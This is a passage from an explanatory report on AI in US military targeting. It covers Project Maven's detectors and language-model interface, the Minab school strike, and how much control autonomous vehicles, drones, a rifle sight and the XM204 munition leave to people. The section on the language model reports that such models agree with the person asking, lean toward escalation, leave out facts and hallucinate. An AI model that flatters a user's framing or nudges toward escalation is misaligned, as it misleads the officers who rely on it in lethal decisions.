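The published results are few and mostly old. In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to analyze video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One figure of about 80% accuracy after a week in identifying people, vehicles and types of building. The team deployed algorithms in Somalia at about the same time. According to Kraus, more than half of the detections there were wrong, even after the operators had begun to find the software useful. In one live raid the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human viewers had missed.

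An accuracy of 80% and a majority of false detections can describe equally good software. In a made-up case, a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A detector finds 90% of the targets, which gives 90 correct flags and 10 misses. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 objects, which gives 198 false alarms. Only 90 of its 288 flags, or about 31%, are right.

Yet the detector classified 9,792 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could advertise 98% accuracy. A detector that never flagged anything would be useless but score 99%. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the tester explains what was counted and how common the targets were. The next table shows results for the same detector when only the number of real targets changes.

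| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 200 | about 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | about 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | about 83% |

An exercise range is closer to the bottom row because the Army has filled it with things to find, while a town is closer to the top row. Software that does well on a range could therefore produce mostly false alarms in a town, even if its error rates were the same in both places.

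The detector in the example would still save a lot of work. If analysts need a minute for each object, they can check the 288 flags in under five hours, while checking all 10,000 objects would take almost 167 hours. But analysts who checked only the flags would never see the 10 targets the detector missed, and if they accepted every flag, they would wrongly approve 198 objects as targets.

The software does not work equally well everywhere. In Ukraine, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Developers cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there. They also improved them by retraining them overnight on new pictures, including some of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She added that a version for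 drones in the Pacific could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer.

These failures all happened because the new pictures differed from the ones in training. The light, dust and vehicles in the desert around Tan-Tan could cause similar failures. There are no public detection rates from Morocco. CSIS reports that Maven as a whole has improved dramatically since 2024, which is plausible given the progress of computer vision, but it gives no new error rates.

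### What the language model adds

Maven's interface probably relied on Anthropic's Claude during the exercise, as unnamed sources told CBS News. CSIS, writing in the first half of 2026, also found that Claude had powered Maven's language features up to then. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the classified networks where Maven runs, so for a time there were few alternatives.

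Palantir has not fully described publicly how Maven answers a question, but tools like it generally work in a similar way. Suppose an officer types, "Which vehicles have moved near the northern bridge since midnight?"

1. The language model turns the question into a formal search, with a type of object (vehicle), an area (perhaps two kilometers around the bridge) and a start time.
2. Ordinary database software runs the search and returns the records that the officer has permission to see.
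3. The program gives these records to the model along with the question.
4. The model writes a short answer. In a well-designed tool, each statement links to the record behind it.

The model can answer without processing any video because other software has already turned the video into records. Manson told Bateman that language models in the Iran war were speeding up the work around computer vision, not using it to find targets. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* cites a later BBC report that data from satellite and drone images went to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for senior officers. Both accounts can be true, because a model given thousands of written detections may find that trucks gather at one warehouse every night and suggest a target without processing any images.

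CSIS lists several tools built on these models. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organization's own data. A third tool lets staff build new functions without writing code. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published test supports either number.

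A language model can fail in ways that image recognition can't, such as by leaving important facts out of a summary. If 40 reports describe a building as a barracks and one mentions children at the gate, a short summary may leave out the children. Every sentence in the summary can be true and linked to a good source, so the officer has no sign that anything is missing. The only sure way to find the omission is to read the reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

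Another error is hallucination, in which the model writes something that no record supports. It might change "two vehicles" to "two launchers" because launchers would fit the rest of the account. A reader who follows the links to the records can catch this more easily.

Mistranslation can happen at two points. The model may turn the question into the wrong search, for example by reading "midnight" as midnight in Washington instead of Morocco. The search then returns real records from the wrong hours, and the answer looks normal. The software may also mistranslate a foreign report, so that "the trucks have not left" becomes "the trucks have left". An Arabic speaker would notice this at once, but the tool in Agadir is supposed to reduce the need for Arabic speakers.

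Manson also said the models tend to agree with the person asking. If an officer asks "Is this the missing launcher?", the model may identify it as the launcher more confidently than if the officer asks what the object could be. She said several studies had also found that the models lean toward escalation. That matters most when an officer asks what to do next, and much less when the officer only wants a list of vehicles.

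No public error rates exist for language models in Maven, from Morocco or from the war. A useful test would give the model real sets of reports and count the important facts it left out, made up or changed. Staff without the model should do the same task, since tired people also miss things.

Even if Claude did well in May, that result would now be out of date. In October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The change followed a dispute over limits on Claude's military use. Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Different models make different mistakes, so the Army would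 have to repeat its tests with each replacement.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven had its largest known use in combat shortly before African Lion 26. The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 in Operation Epic Fury and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. According to Terrill, officials reported more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Stanley gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The military has used the system to process about 6 million pages of text a day. Reporters have also linked Maven to the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but in much less detail.

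These numbers measure how much the military attacked, and Maven was only one reason it attacked that much. Manson pointed out to Hendrix that hitting 1,000 targets in a day is not necessarily due to AI. It also takes enough aircraft and missiles, and staff may have picked many of the targets long before the war. A count of strikes does not show how many hit what the staff believed they were hitting.

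Sankar has said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike, which is too short for anyone to review the evidence on a target, so either his claim leaves out checks that other people made earlier or the checks were very thin.

In the campaign's gravest known error, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not released its report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when Bloomberg's investigation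 appeared in September. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed that old entry into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven's output listed the school as a recommended target for the first day.

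Better image recognition alone would not necessarily have prevented this, because the mistake was already in the database. The New Indian Express points out that the reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself. Maven carried a false record quickly through a process in which people had less time than usual. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took several minutes. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

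The officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Sankar called Bloomberg's account of overreliance inaccurate and thought human error was likely, according to Clubic. Both explanations could be partly right, since software can work as its contract requires while its users believe it does more. It is unclear whether a language model played any part. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude for the strike.

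People also make such mistakes without Maven, as in August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Kraus recounts that a member of the Maven team later argued that using AI to analyze the drone's video would have saved them. It might have, if the software had spotted the civilians and the crew had believed the result. At Minab, a person or a program could have found the discrepancy by checking the database entry against recent satellite pictures.

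Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed.

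## Which functions of the robots and drones were automated

Maven and its language model handled information in the headquarters at Agadir. The robots and drones at Cap Draa moved among soldiers, and many carried weapons. The word "autonomous", which companies and Army writers used for several of these machines, describes a single function better than a whole machine, because a vehicle can drive itself while a person fires its gun.

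A weapon's main functions are moving into position, finding a target, aiming and firing. Finding a target includes identifying it, since a sensor can detect movement long before anyone knows what is moving. Software can take over one function and leave the rest to people, even on a machine the Army already owns. According to Defence Blog's *Overland AI showcases drone-ready combat vehicle*, Overland AI installed its driving software on a small General Dynamics cargo vehicle in 2025 so that the vehicle could drive itself. Soldiers had previously controlled it by hand through a tether.

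The table shows who or what performs each function in five weapons from the exercise. The Bumblebee row describes the drone's second version, although the soldiers in Morocco probably trained on the first.

| Weapon | Moving | Finding a target | Aiming | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULTRA with machine gun | Software, to a point that a person picks | A person, as far as is known | A person, remotely | A person, remotely |
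| FPV attack drone | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Bumblebee V2 interceptor | Pilot, with software controlling speed at the end | Software recognizes drones, a person chooses | Software, after locking on | The drone rams the target after a person starts the attack |
| Rifle with Smart Shooter sight | Soldier | Software marks objects, the soldier chooses | Soldier points the rifle, software calculates where the bullet must go | Soldier holds the trigger, software picks the moment |
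| XM204 munition | Stays where a person or vehicle puts it | Sensors | Sensors | Sensors |

### How ULTRA finds its way

Overland AI calls ULTRA "fully autonomous". Byron Boots, the company's chief executive, explained the term to American reporters after the Marine Corps ordered self-driving vehicles in June 2026. According to HotNews.ro's *Schimbare de abordare a pușcașilor marini americani*, he said such a vehicle can perceive its surroundings, build a representation of them, plan a route and control itself along the way. The definition covers only driving, so a vehicle can meet it without having any automated weapon. An operator can still take over the steering remotely.

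Wu (2025), in *Overland AI*, a company profile for investors, gives the fullest public description of the driving software, OverDrive. It works in three stages:

1. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, build a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. The software separates the ground from objects standing on it and from things overhead, such as branches. It also labels objects, because the vehicle can push through a bush but has to go around a rock.
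2. The software simulates possible paths and estimates how the vehicle would behave on each. It then picks the safest.
3. The vehicle follows that path and updates the model as new ground comes into view.

Off-road robots have worked in roughly this way for years. Crusher, an older vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University's NREC laboratory, started with a planned route and replanned several times a second when its sensors found obstacles the plan had missed, according to the laboratory's *Off-Road Autonomy*. Overland AI developed its software partly in a three-year program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company says OverDrive needs no route mapped in advance and can handle sand, mud, brush and ice.

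If an operator clicks on a point two kilometers away and the vehicle's sensors detect a ditch along the way, the software compares routes around it and chooses one without the operator's approval. It treats a route as safe if the vehicle is unlikely to tip over or get stuck. That route could still run along a ridge in full view of an enemy gun, and the public descriptions don't mention any calculation of that risk. To keep the vehicle under cover, the operator can place several points along a valley instead of one at the far end.

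It is unclear exactly which sensors ULTRA had in Morocco, and Overland AI did not disclose the full set to Military & Aerospace Electronics. The company says OverDrive uses passive sensors, which send out no signal for an enemy to detect, but Wu also lists lidar, which sends out light.

The operator uses a laptop program called OverWatch, which shows the vehicles on a map. *U.S. Army tests innovative autonomous tactical vehicle prototype* (Ostendorf, 2025) reports that soldiers can also program patterns of movement in advance. Overland AI (2026) says that soldiers in Morocco could plan missions and direct more than one vehicle on their own within hours, and that they found OverWatch easier to learn than the controls of other robots they had trained on. The company did not publish how many soldiers it asked or what they answered.

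Automated driving matters most when the radio link fails. Overland AI pointed out in June 2026 that a remote-controlled vehicle occupies one operator full time and can't continue its mission if an enemy jams the signal. ULTRA plans its route on board, so it can keep driving. But Ostendorf reports that soldiers have full oversight only while the vehicle is connected. Jamming could therefore leave ULTRA driving toward its destination while its operator could neither see through its cameras nor fire its remote-controlled gun, which is one practical reason to automate the gun as well.

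### What the two vehicles did in Morocco

In the counterattack, the ULTRA with the machine gun drove past the front line of friendly troops to where it could cover them. The second vehicle cleared the wire with the Anti-Personnel Obstacle Breaching System, a line of small explosive charges that a rocket pulls across an obstacle. In the defense scenario, one ULTRA laid XM204 mines.

The software drove in each case. A person operated the machine gun remotely through a mount called the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station. These mounts usually steady the gun and correct the aim for distance, so they automate a little of the aiming even when a person chooses the target and fires. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the operator also set off the charge against the wire.

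Covering fire is meant to make the enemy take cover, so it doesn't have to hit anyone. But the gunner has to know where friendly soldiers are and stop or shift the fire before they cross in front of the gun. At Cap Draa the gunner had to judge this through cameras. Software that took over the gun would need to make the same judgment through dust and smoke.

According to Overland AI, the vehicles were ready within 24 hours of arriving in the desert and got through berms, tank walls, ditches and minefields. The company did not report how often an operator had to take over the steering, or whether a vehicle got stuck. Without this information, it is unclear how much of the driving was automated. An operator who has to help a vehicle every 500 meters is close to driving it by remote control, and has much less time for other work than one who helps once in 50 kilometers.

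Tim Bishop, the company's director of business development, told CBS News that the vehicle could technically decide for itself when to open fire. In October 2025, AimLock had announced that it would fit its automated targeting and engagement systems to ULTRA, according to *Autonomous land systems to integrate multimission defense systems* (Daigle, 2025). Nobody has reported that the vehicles in Morocco carried AimLock equipment. In other research, DARPA has tested four ground robots that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

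Bishop's claim is therefore believable, but the hard part would be deciding what to shoot. If the software misidentified a farmer as a soldier, the gun could kill him, whereas OverDrive loses only a few seconds when it misidentifies a bush as a rock and drives around it. The software would also have to recognize people who are wounded or trying to surrender, and driving successfully across a desert is no evidence that it could.

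### Did two robots replace 40 people?

Lt. Gasparri of the 173rd Airborne Brigade estimated that two robots had replaced about 40 people in one exercise. He was talking about breaching, but CBS News did not list the tasks he had counted. Forty people is about the size of an infantry platoon, so he may have been comparing the robots with a platoon that would otherwise have fired at the defenders and cleared the wire.

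Army doctrine divides a breach into five tasks: suppressing the enemy with fire, obscuring the enemy's view with smoke, securing the area around the obstacle, opening a lane, and assaulting through it. The two ULTRAs suppressed the enemy and opened a lane. There is no report that they laid smoke or secured the area, and soldiers still advanced on foot. Mortars, artillery and drones were also used at Cap Draa, so the robots may not have done all the suppressing.

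Robots also create work for people. In a 2025 trial, soldiers from four brigades carried out 15 missions with two ULTRAs. They checked the vehicles, swapped equipment, loaded munitions and planned the routes, according to Defense and Munitions' *Overland AI*. In Morocco, the company's own staff trained soldiers and Marines from three units. Drones need similar care. *Hawkeye Platoon leads Army innovation with tactical drones, 3D-printed lethality* (Conley, 2025) shows a sergeant in another part of the 173rd repairing a drone in a mobile workshop. Someone also has to guard a parked vehicle that carries a machine gun and explosives.

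If two ULTRAs needed two operators, two mechanics and six guards, the brigade would save 30 people instead of 40. But those ten could stay behind a hill, while the platoon would have been within range of the enemy's machine guns. Gasparri's figure could therefore be right as the number of people the robots kept out of danger, but too high as the number the brigade could do without. He probably meant the number kept out of danger, since he spoke about protecting soldiers and moving faster.

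A similar breach in Louisiana used far more machines. On 13 April 2026, a week before African Lion began, the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Mobile Brigade attacked a defended obstacle at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where Army brigades fight mock battles. Welch (2026) reported in *Preparing for the future fight* that the brigade commander considered the breach a success. News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026) gives the details. Soldiers attacked bunkers, machine-gun nests and wire with 25 drones they had assembled themselves. Other drones attacked jammers or dropped smoke, bringing the total to 35. Two ground robots packed with explosives then destroyed the remaining mines and wire.

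The commander, Col. Ryan Bell, said the robots had spared engineers from crawling up to the wire with an explosive tube. He compared the drones mainly with artillery, and said that they and the explosives cost less than three barrages. So most of the machines in Louisiana did work that shells might have done, and only some replaced people at the obstacle. Comparing the number of machines with the number of soldiers would make the Louisiana breach look much less efficient than the one in Morocco, although the robots in Louisiana did more of the five tasks.

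The Army Research Laboratory has used a simulation to test how many people it takes to run a mixed force. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that 13 soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a set of launched drones against a human-controlled enemy force. They coordinated well over two weeks, and their own ratings of their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. A simulation would normally leave out repairs, refueling and guard duty. A count from Morocco that included those jobs would be the best test of Gasparri's estimate, but the Army has not published one.

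### ULTRA's trials elsewhere

ULTRA carried supplies in most of its other trials. In July 2025, it brought them to mortar crews of the 173rd at exercise Agile Spirit in the country of Georgia. Ostendorf, an Army writer, reported that it detected changes in the terrain and adjusted its course to find a clear path. One mortarman had trained on it in Germany about two months earlier, so some of the brigade knew the vehicle before African Lion.

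Overland AI announced in January 2026 that California's firefighting agency had tried two ULTRAs at Camp Pendleton. They carried food, water, hoses and batteries toward a fire line and had a camera to monitor the area. These vehicles used the same driving software as the armed ones and differed only in the equipment on board.

The most demanding trial was a month in Louisiana with a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division, which trained there shortly before the 101st. Overland AI reported in April 2026 that four vehicles had operated by day and night over distances of more than ten kilometers and had cut the time for delivering supplies by about half. The company gave no delivery times or number of trips, so it is hard to know whether the vehicles drove faster or left sooner because nobody had to assemble a crew and escort.

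The ULTRA vehicles drove themselves on an eight-kilometer supply trip to a sniper team. Soldiers had the idea of sending a second ULTRA as a decoy to draw attention away from the one with the supplies. On another mission, ULTRA scouted a route and found obstacles that engineers then planned to breach. Vehicles with extra sensors also detected and tracked drones. The company did not mention any shooting by the vehicles.

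In April 2026 Overland AI said that a prototype of a different vehicle, the Marine Corps' ROGUE Fires remotely operated missile launcher, had used its software to drive over mixed terrain for several hours without human intervention. This is the company's strongest claim about driving, but it did not say how far the vehicle went or how rough the ground was.

The Marine Corps' later order supports the company's claims about driving more than its claims about combat. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Marines ordered about a dozen vehicles and plan to use them first for resupply. The Army has kept testing robots for more dangerous work. Defense News' *Army tests autonomous mass minelaying* (2026) reports that soldiers attached a mine dispenser to an unmanned truck in July. Military Times described a more recent experiment at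 Fort Bragg with self-driving trucks, drone swarms and an anti-drone turret whose weapon a person still had to authorize.

### Attack drones and the Bayonet Innovation Team

The attack drones in Morocco were much less automated than ULTRA. The pilot of an FPV drone flies it, finds the target, aims and attacks. 1st Lt. Aiden Roberts of the Bayonet Innovation Team called such drones "basically steerable mortars" in DVIDS's *Paratrooper innovation* (2025), an article about the team's new workshop in Vicenza, Italy.

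Small Wars Journal reports that the team blew up 11 targets in a single day at African Lion, using Army explosives and a commercial arming device, which makes a charge ready to explode. This shows that homemade drones could carry and detonate live charges, which is useful to a brigade that wants to build its own weapons. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because there is no public count of drones launched or misses. Hitting 11 targets with 11 drones would be excellent, and doing it with 40 would still be respectable for cheap weapons. It is also unclear whether the targets moved or how far away they were.

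The word "autonomous" has also caused confusion in accounts of the team's earlier work. DVIDS's *Sky Soldiers showcase their collaborative innovation efforts at LANDEURO* (2025) says the team carried out the brigade's first live attack with FPV drones on "autonomous moving targets" in Lithuania in May 2025. "Autonomous" here describes the targets, which moved on their own. The article also says the team trains and certifies operators who build their own drones.

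Flying these drones well takes practice. At Fort Rucker, Alabama, in August 2025, the team used an FPV drone carrying an explosive charge to destroy another aircraft in flight. The U.S. Army's *Paratroopers make history with US Army's first drone-on-drone strike* calls this a first for a conventional Army unit and stresses how difficult it was. In Morocco the brigade was still teaching beginners. Kamara photographed a cannon crew member launching a drone on 2 May and a fire control specialist learning to fly one.

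### The Bumblebee interceptor

The Bumblebee's software is meant to let soldiers without much skill hit another drone. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the Bumblebee's maker, Perennial Autonomy, under the name Project Eagle. A source close to the company told Rozouvan that the drone's AI identifies possible targets and the human operator chooses among them. The source added that the company had "intentionally built" the drone not to be fully autonomous.

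The soldiers in Morocco probably had the first version. Their instructors came from the 7th Army Training Command, which was already training soldiers to use the drone in Germany on 28 January. The Army agreed to buy the second version two days later, with deliveries due to start in March, according to Scher (2026), in *JIATF-401 acquires advanced kinetic counter-drone system to enhance warfighter lethality*. A photograph with Rozouvan's article shows a soldier in Germany with the first version on 20 March, but a few of the newer drones could have reached Morocco by late April.

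The two versions differ in how much help they give the pilot. The first has a fixed camera and only a limited ability to hit other aircraft, according to Janes' *Special Report* (2026). The second has a camera that can turn, more sensors and automatic speed control in the final approach. The pilot can let it hold its position while trying to lock on to a target. The software then tracks the target, and the drone rams it. Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley, of the task force testing the drone, said judging the final speed is the hardest part for any operator. With the second version, the operator only has to nudge it.

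In July 2026 Army Rangers flew the second version at Fort Benning while Janes watched. Several drones hit their targets, but in a handful of cases the interceptor flew past and succeeded only on a later attempt. In one case it locked on at low altitude and then lost track. The software has more trouble picking out a drone against trees than against clear sky. The target drones also followed preprogrammed paths and did not take evasive action. Rowley said the technology was "definitely not there yet", and Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reported that it needed more development before production. The Rangers were experienced pilots, and Rowley wanted novices for the next test because the software is mainly meant to make experience unnecessary.

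Calibre Defence's *Bumblebee drone to bolster US counter-UAS capabilities* recounts an earlier report from Ukraine, apparently about the same model, in which drones attacked Russian soldiers in a building. Jamming interfered with the command link, and a drone finished the attack in autonomous mode. A person had chosen to attack, but once the link failed, nobody could have called the drone off if a civilian had appeared. The earlier report gave a direct-hit rate above 70%, but that does not measure how often the drones hit the wrong people.

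At African Lion, an Army instructor told Roldan that operators could run several Bumblebees from one ground station and give them tasks at the same time. Since one person can't steer two fast drones by hand through two video feeds, either several pilots share a station or the drones do part of the flying themselves. Roldan's article does not explain which.

### The quadcopter with a rifle

Much less is known about the quadcopter with a nine-millimeter rifle. CBS News saw it but did not report who aimed or fired the weapon, or whether it fired at all. The U.S. Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* describes the Army's own small gun for drones, along with equipment to aim it. That gun fires a 5.56-millimeter round, so it is probably a different weapon from the one in Morocco.

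A gun on a quadcopter is hard to aim, because wind moves the drone and each shot pushes it backward. Software almost certainly keeps the aircraft level, as it does on ordinary camera drones, and it may steady the gun too. A person would still have to choose the target and fire. VICE News (2026), which filmed at the exercise, wrote in a video caption that a human was in the loop "with anything lethal". That would include this quadcopter, but the statement was a general one.

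### A rifle sight that times the shot

Smart Shooter's sights are harder to classify because the soldier and the computer share control of firing. At African Lion, soldiers used the sights on M4 rifles to shoot at the Bayonet Innovation Team's drones. The model was probably the SMASH 2000L. The Army ordered $13 million worth of these sights for units that try out new equipment, according to ASDNews' *SMARTSHOOTER Awarded a $13M US Army Contract for SMASH 2000L* (2025), and Army Recognition describes that model on an Army M4A1.

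A shot at a drone goes roughly as follows:

1. The soldier points the rifle toward the drone. The sight's software finds objects in view and draws a box around a possible target.
2. The soldier chooses the target and presses a button to lock on.
3. The computer follows the target and calculates where it will be when a bullet arrives.
4. The soldier pulls the trigger and holds it, but the rifle does not fire yet.
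5. The soldier keeps the sight on the target. When the barrel points at the right place, the computer lets the rifle fire.

The calculation helps because a rifle bullet takes about a quarter of a second to travel 200 meters. A drone crossing at 20 meters per second moves five meters in that time, so the soldier has to aim well ahead of a target the size of a dinner plate. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 2000 PLUS* (2022) lists a related model's daytime range as 200 meters against small drones and 300 meters against ground targets.

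The soldier decides whether to shoot and at what. While the soldier holds the trigger, the computer times the shot and can also prevent it. A British soldier told Janes that the sight releases the trigger only if the best possible shot is available. *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army’s Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (2020) describes a version in which a special pistol grip keeps the weapon from firing until the rifle is lined up with the target. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the computer can fire while the soldier's finger is off the trigger.

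The delay between pulling the trigger and firing still matters. If a soldier locks on to a drone flying low over a street and the rifle takes two seconds to line up after the trigger is pulled, someone could step onto a balcony behind the drone in that time. The computer checks whether the bullet will hit the drone, but the published descriptions don't mention any check for people behind it. The soldier has to notice the person and release the trigger in time. A soldier with an ordinary rifle also has to look out for bystanders, but that rifle fires as soon as the trigger moves far enough.

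The soldier could also lock on to the wrong target, such as a friendly drone, and the sight would then help hit it. The company advertises a 95% hit rate, according to We Are The Mighty, while Army Recognition writes that the rifle fires only when a hit is "assured". But the computer can only predict where the drone will be, and the drone may turn after the bullet has left the barrel. Nobody has published how many drones the soldiers in Morocco shot at or hit.

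### A munition that waits for a vehicle

The XM204 uses simpler technology than the rifle sight, but it leaves more of the attack to a machine. Textron makes it to stop armored vehicles. Each unit weighs 38 kilograms and holds four smaller munitions, according to *AUSA 2024* (Wasserbly, 2024). Someone chooses where to put it and sets it to destroy itself after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. An Army briefing by Armstrong shows a 30-minute safety timer, presumably to let soldiers leave before the munition becomes active.

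From then on, the launcher uses its sensors to find and attack vehicles without further action by a soldier. A seismic sensor picks up vibrations in the ground, an acoustic sensor picks up sound, and a radar on a short mast watches the area. They are meant to tell vehicles from people. When they detect a suitable vehicle, the launcher fires one of its munitions, which has its own sensors and shoots a piece of metal through the vehicle's thin roof. According to Armstrong's briefing, one launcher can engage several targets at once. A single decision by a soldier can lead to four attacks, and with the longest setting the last could come two weeks later.

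The person who places an XM204 decides to target any vehicle that enters a certain area during a certain period. This can be a sound decision on a desert track that only enemy tanks will use, but it is much riskier on a road that refugees might take the next day. A soldier using the rifle sight sees the actual target and can change their mind until the last moment, while the soldier who placed the XM204 may be many kilometers away when it goes off.

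The sensors' ability to recognize an enemy is also uncertain. Chambers and Dawoud (2025), in *Army’s XM204 terrain-shaping munition set for fielding in Europe*, write that the sensors detect "enemy vehicles", but Wasserbly describes only a distinction between vehicles and people. American tanks, Russian tanks and bulldozers all shake the ground. Schauer (2023), in *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground conducts groundbreaking munition test*, reported that the Army eventually wants soldiers to switch whole fields of such munitions on and off remotely so that friendly forces can pass, which would hardly be necessary if the sensors could reliably recognize friendly forces.

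The Army has built in some safeguards. Soldiers can pick up and move a munition they have not armed. The timer should prevent it from killing someone years after a war, as old landmines do, but it does not protect a bus that arrives before the time runs out.

ULTRA changes how soldiers lay these munitions. Wasserbly calls the XM204 "manually emplaced", meaning that soldiers carry it into position and see the ground for themselves. ULTRA can carry 1,000 pounds, so it could take up to 11 XM204s by weight, if they fit. Combat engineers had tried an earlier Overland AI vehicle for laying obstacles far ahead of friendly troops, according to Defence Blog's *Overland AI demos self-driving tactical vehicle to US forces*. With a vehicle like this, operators pick the spot on a map and see it only through cameras, so they may easily miss a farm track.

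The vehicle in Morocco may not have laid live munitions. Overland AI wrote that it had emplaced XM204 munitions, but there is also a training device, according to the U.S. Army's *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*. Training devices would have been the sensible choice with soldiers moving around the range. If they were used, the exercise tested whether a robot could put the munitions in the right place, and probably did not test the sensors that control when the munitions fire.

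## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A soldier who places an XM204 chooses only an area and a period, while the pilot of an FPV drone chooses each target. Soldiers and officials usually describe such differences by a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

### Three kinds of human control

With a human in the loop, a weapon cannot strike until a person approves the strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and strikes targets, and no person can step in.

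Levels of human control are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose an automated gun guarding a base detects a small drone ten seconds away while its operator is asleep. If the operator has to approve each shot, the drone gets through. If the operator only supervises, the gun fires, but it would also fire at a friendly drone. If there is no operator, or no working link to one, nobody can correct the gun's mistakes.

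A stop button is useful only if the operator has time to press it. If a gun fires after two seconds and its operator needs four to recognize a friendly drone, the operator can't save the drone. The gun's maker could still truthfully say that a person supervises the gun and has a stop button.

The artillery drill in Agadir had a human in the loop, because the software could not fire the guns without a person's order. The three-minute decision time limited how much that person could check, but it doesn't change the classification.

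Leonguerrero told CBS News that some systems already decide when to fire without a human in the loop, which saves more time. He would not say which real operations had used them, if any. Officers often decline to discuss operations, so his refusal is weak evidence either way. His claim that such systems exist is easy to believe, since the US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Letting software choose people or vehicles as targets in places where civilians live is a much bigger step.

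According to Small Wars Journal, the US military is committed to keeping a human either in or on the loop, and Anderson and Gasparri both defended this principle in the Vice News film. The commitment still allows a weapon to fire without anyone's approval if a human is on the loop. The journal's staff thought having a human on the loop looked more and more like "a placeholder" as attacks speed up.

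### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out the main US rules. The first version, issued in November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 version kept this idea. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

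The directive doesn't use the language of loops. Its own terms match the everyday ones roughly as follows.

| Term in the directive | What the weapon does | Nearest everyday term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and stop it | Human on the loop |
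| Autonomous, without supervision | Selects and engages targets itself after activation | Human out of the loop |

The match is imperfect because a homing missile is semi-autonomous if an operator chose its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely mix up these categories and recommends tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite.

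US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but its central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. An officer could therefore meet the requirement by checking that nobody lives in a valley and then switching on an autonomous weapon there for an hour, without seeing the individual targets.

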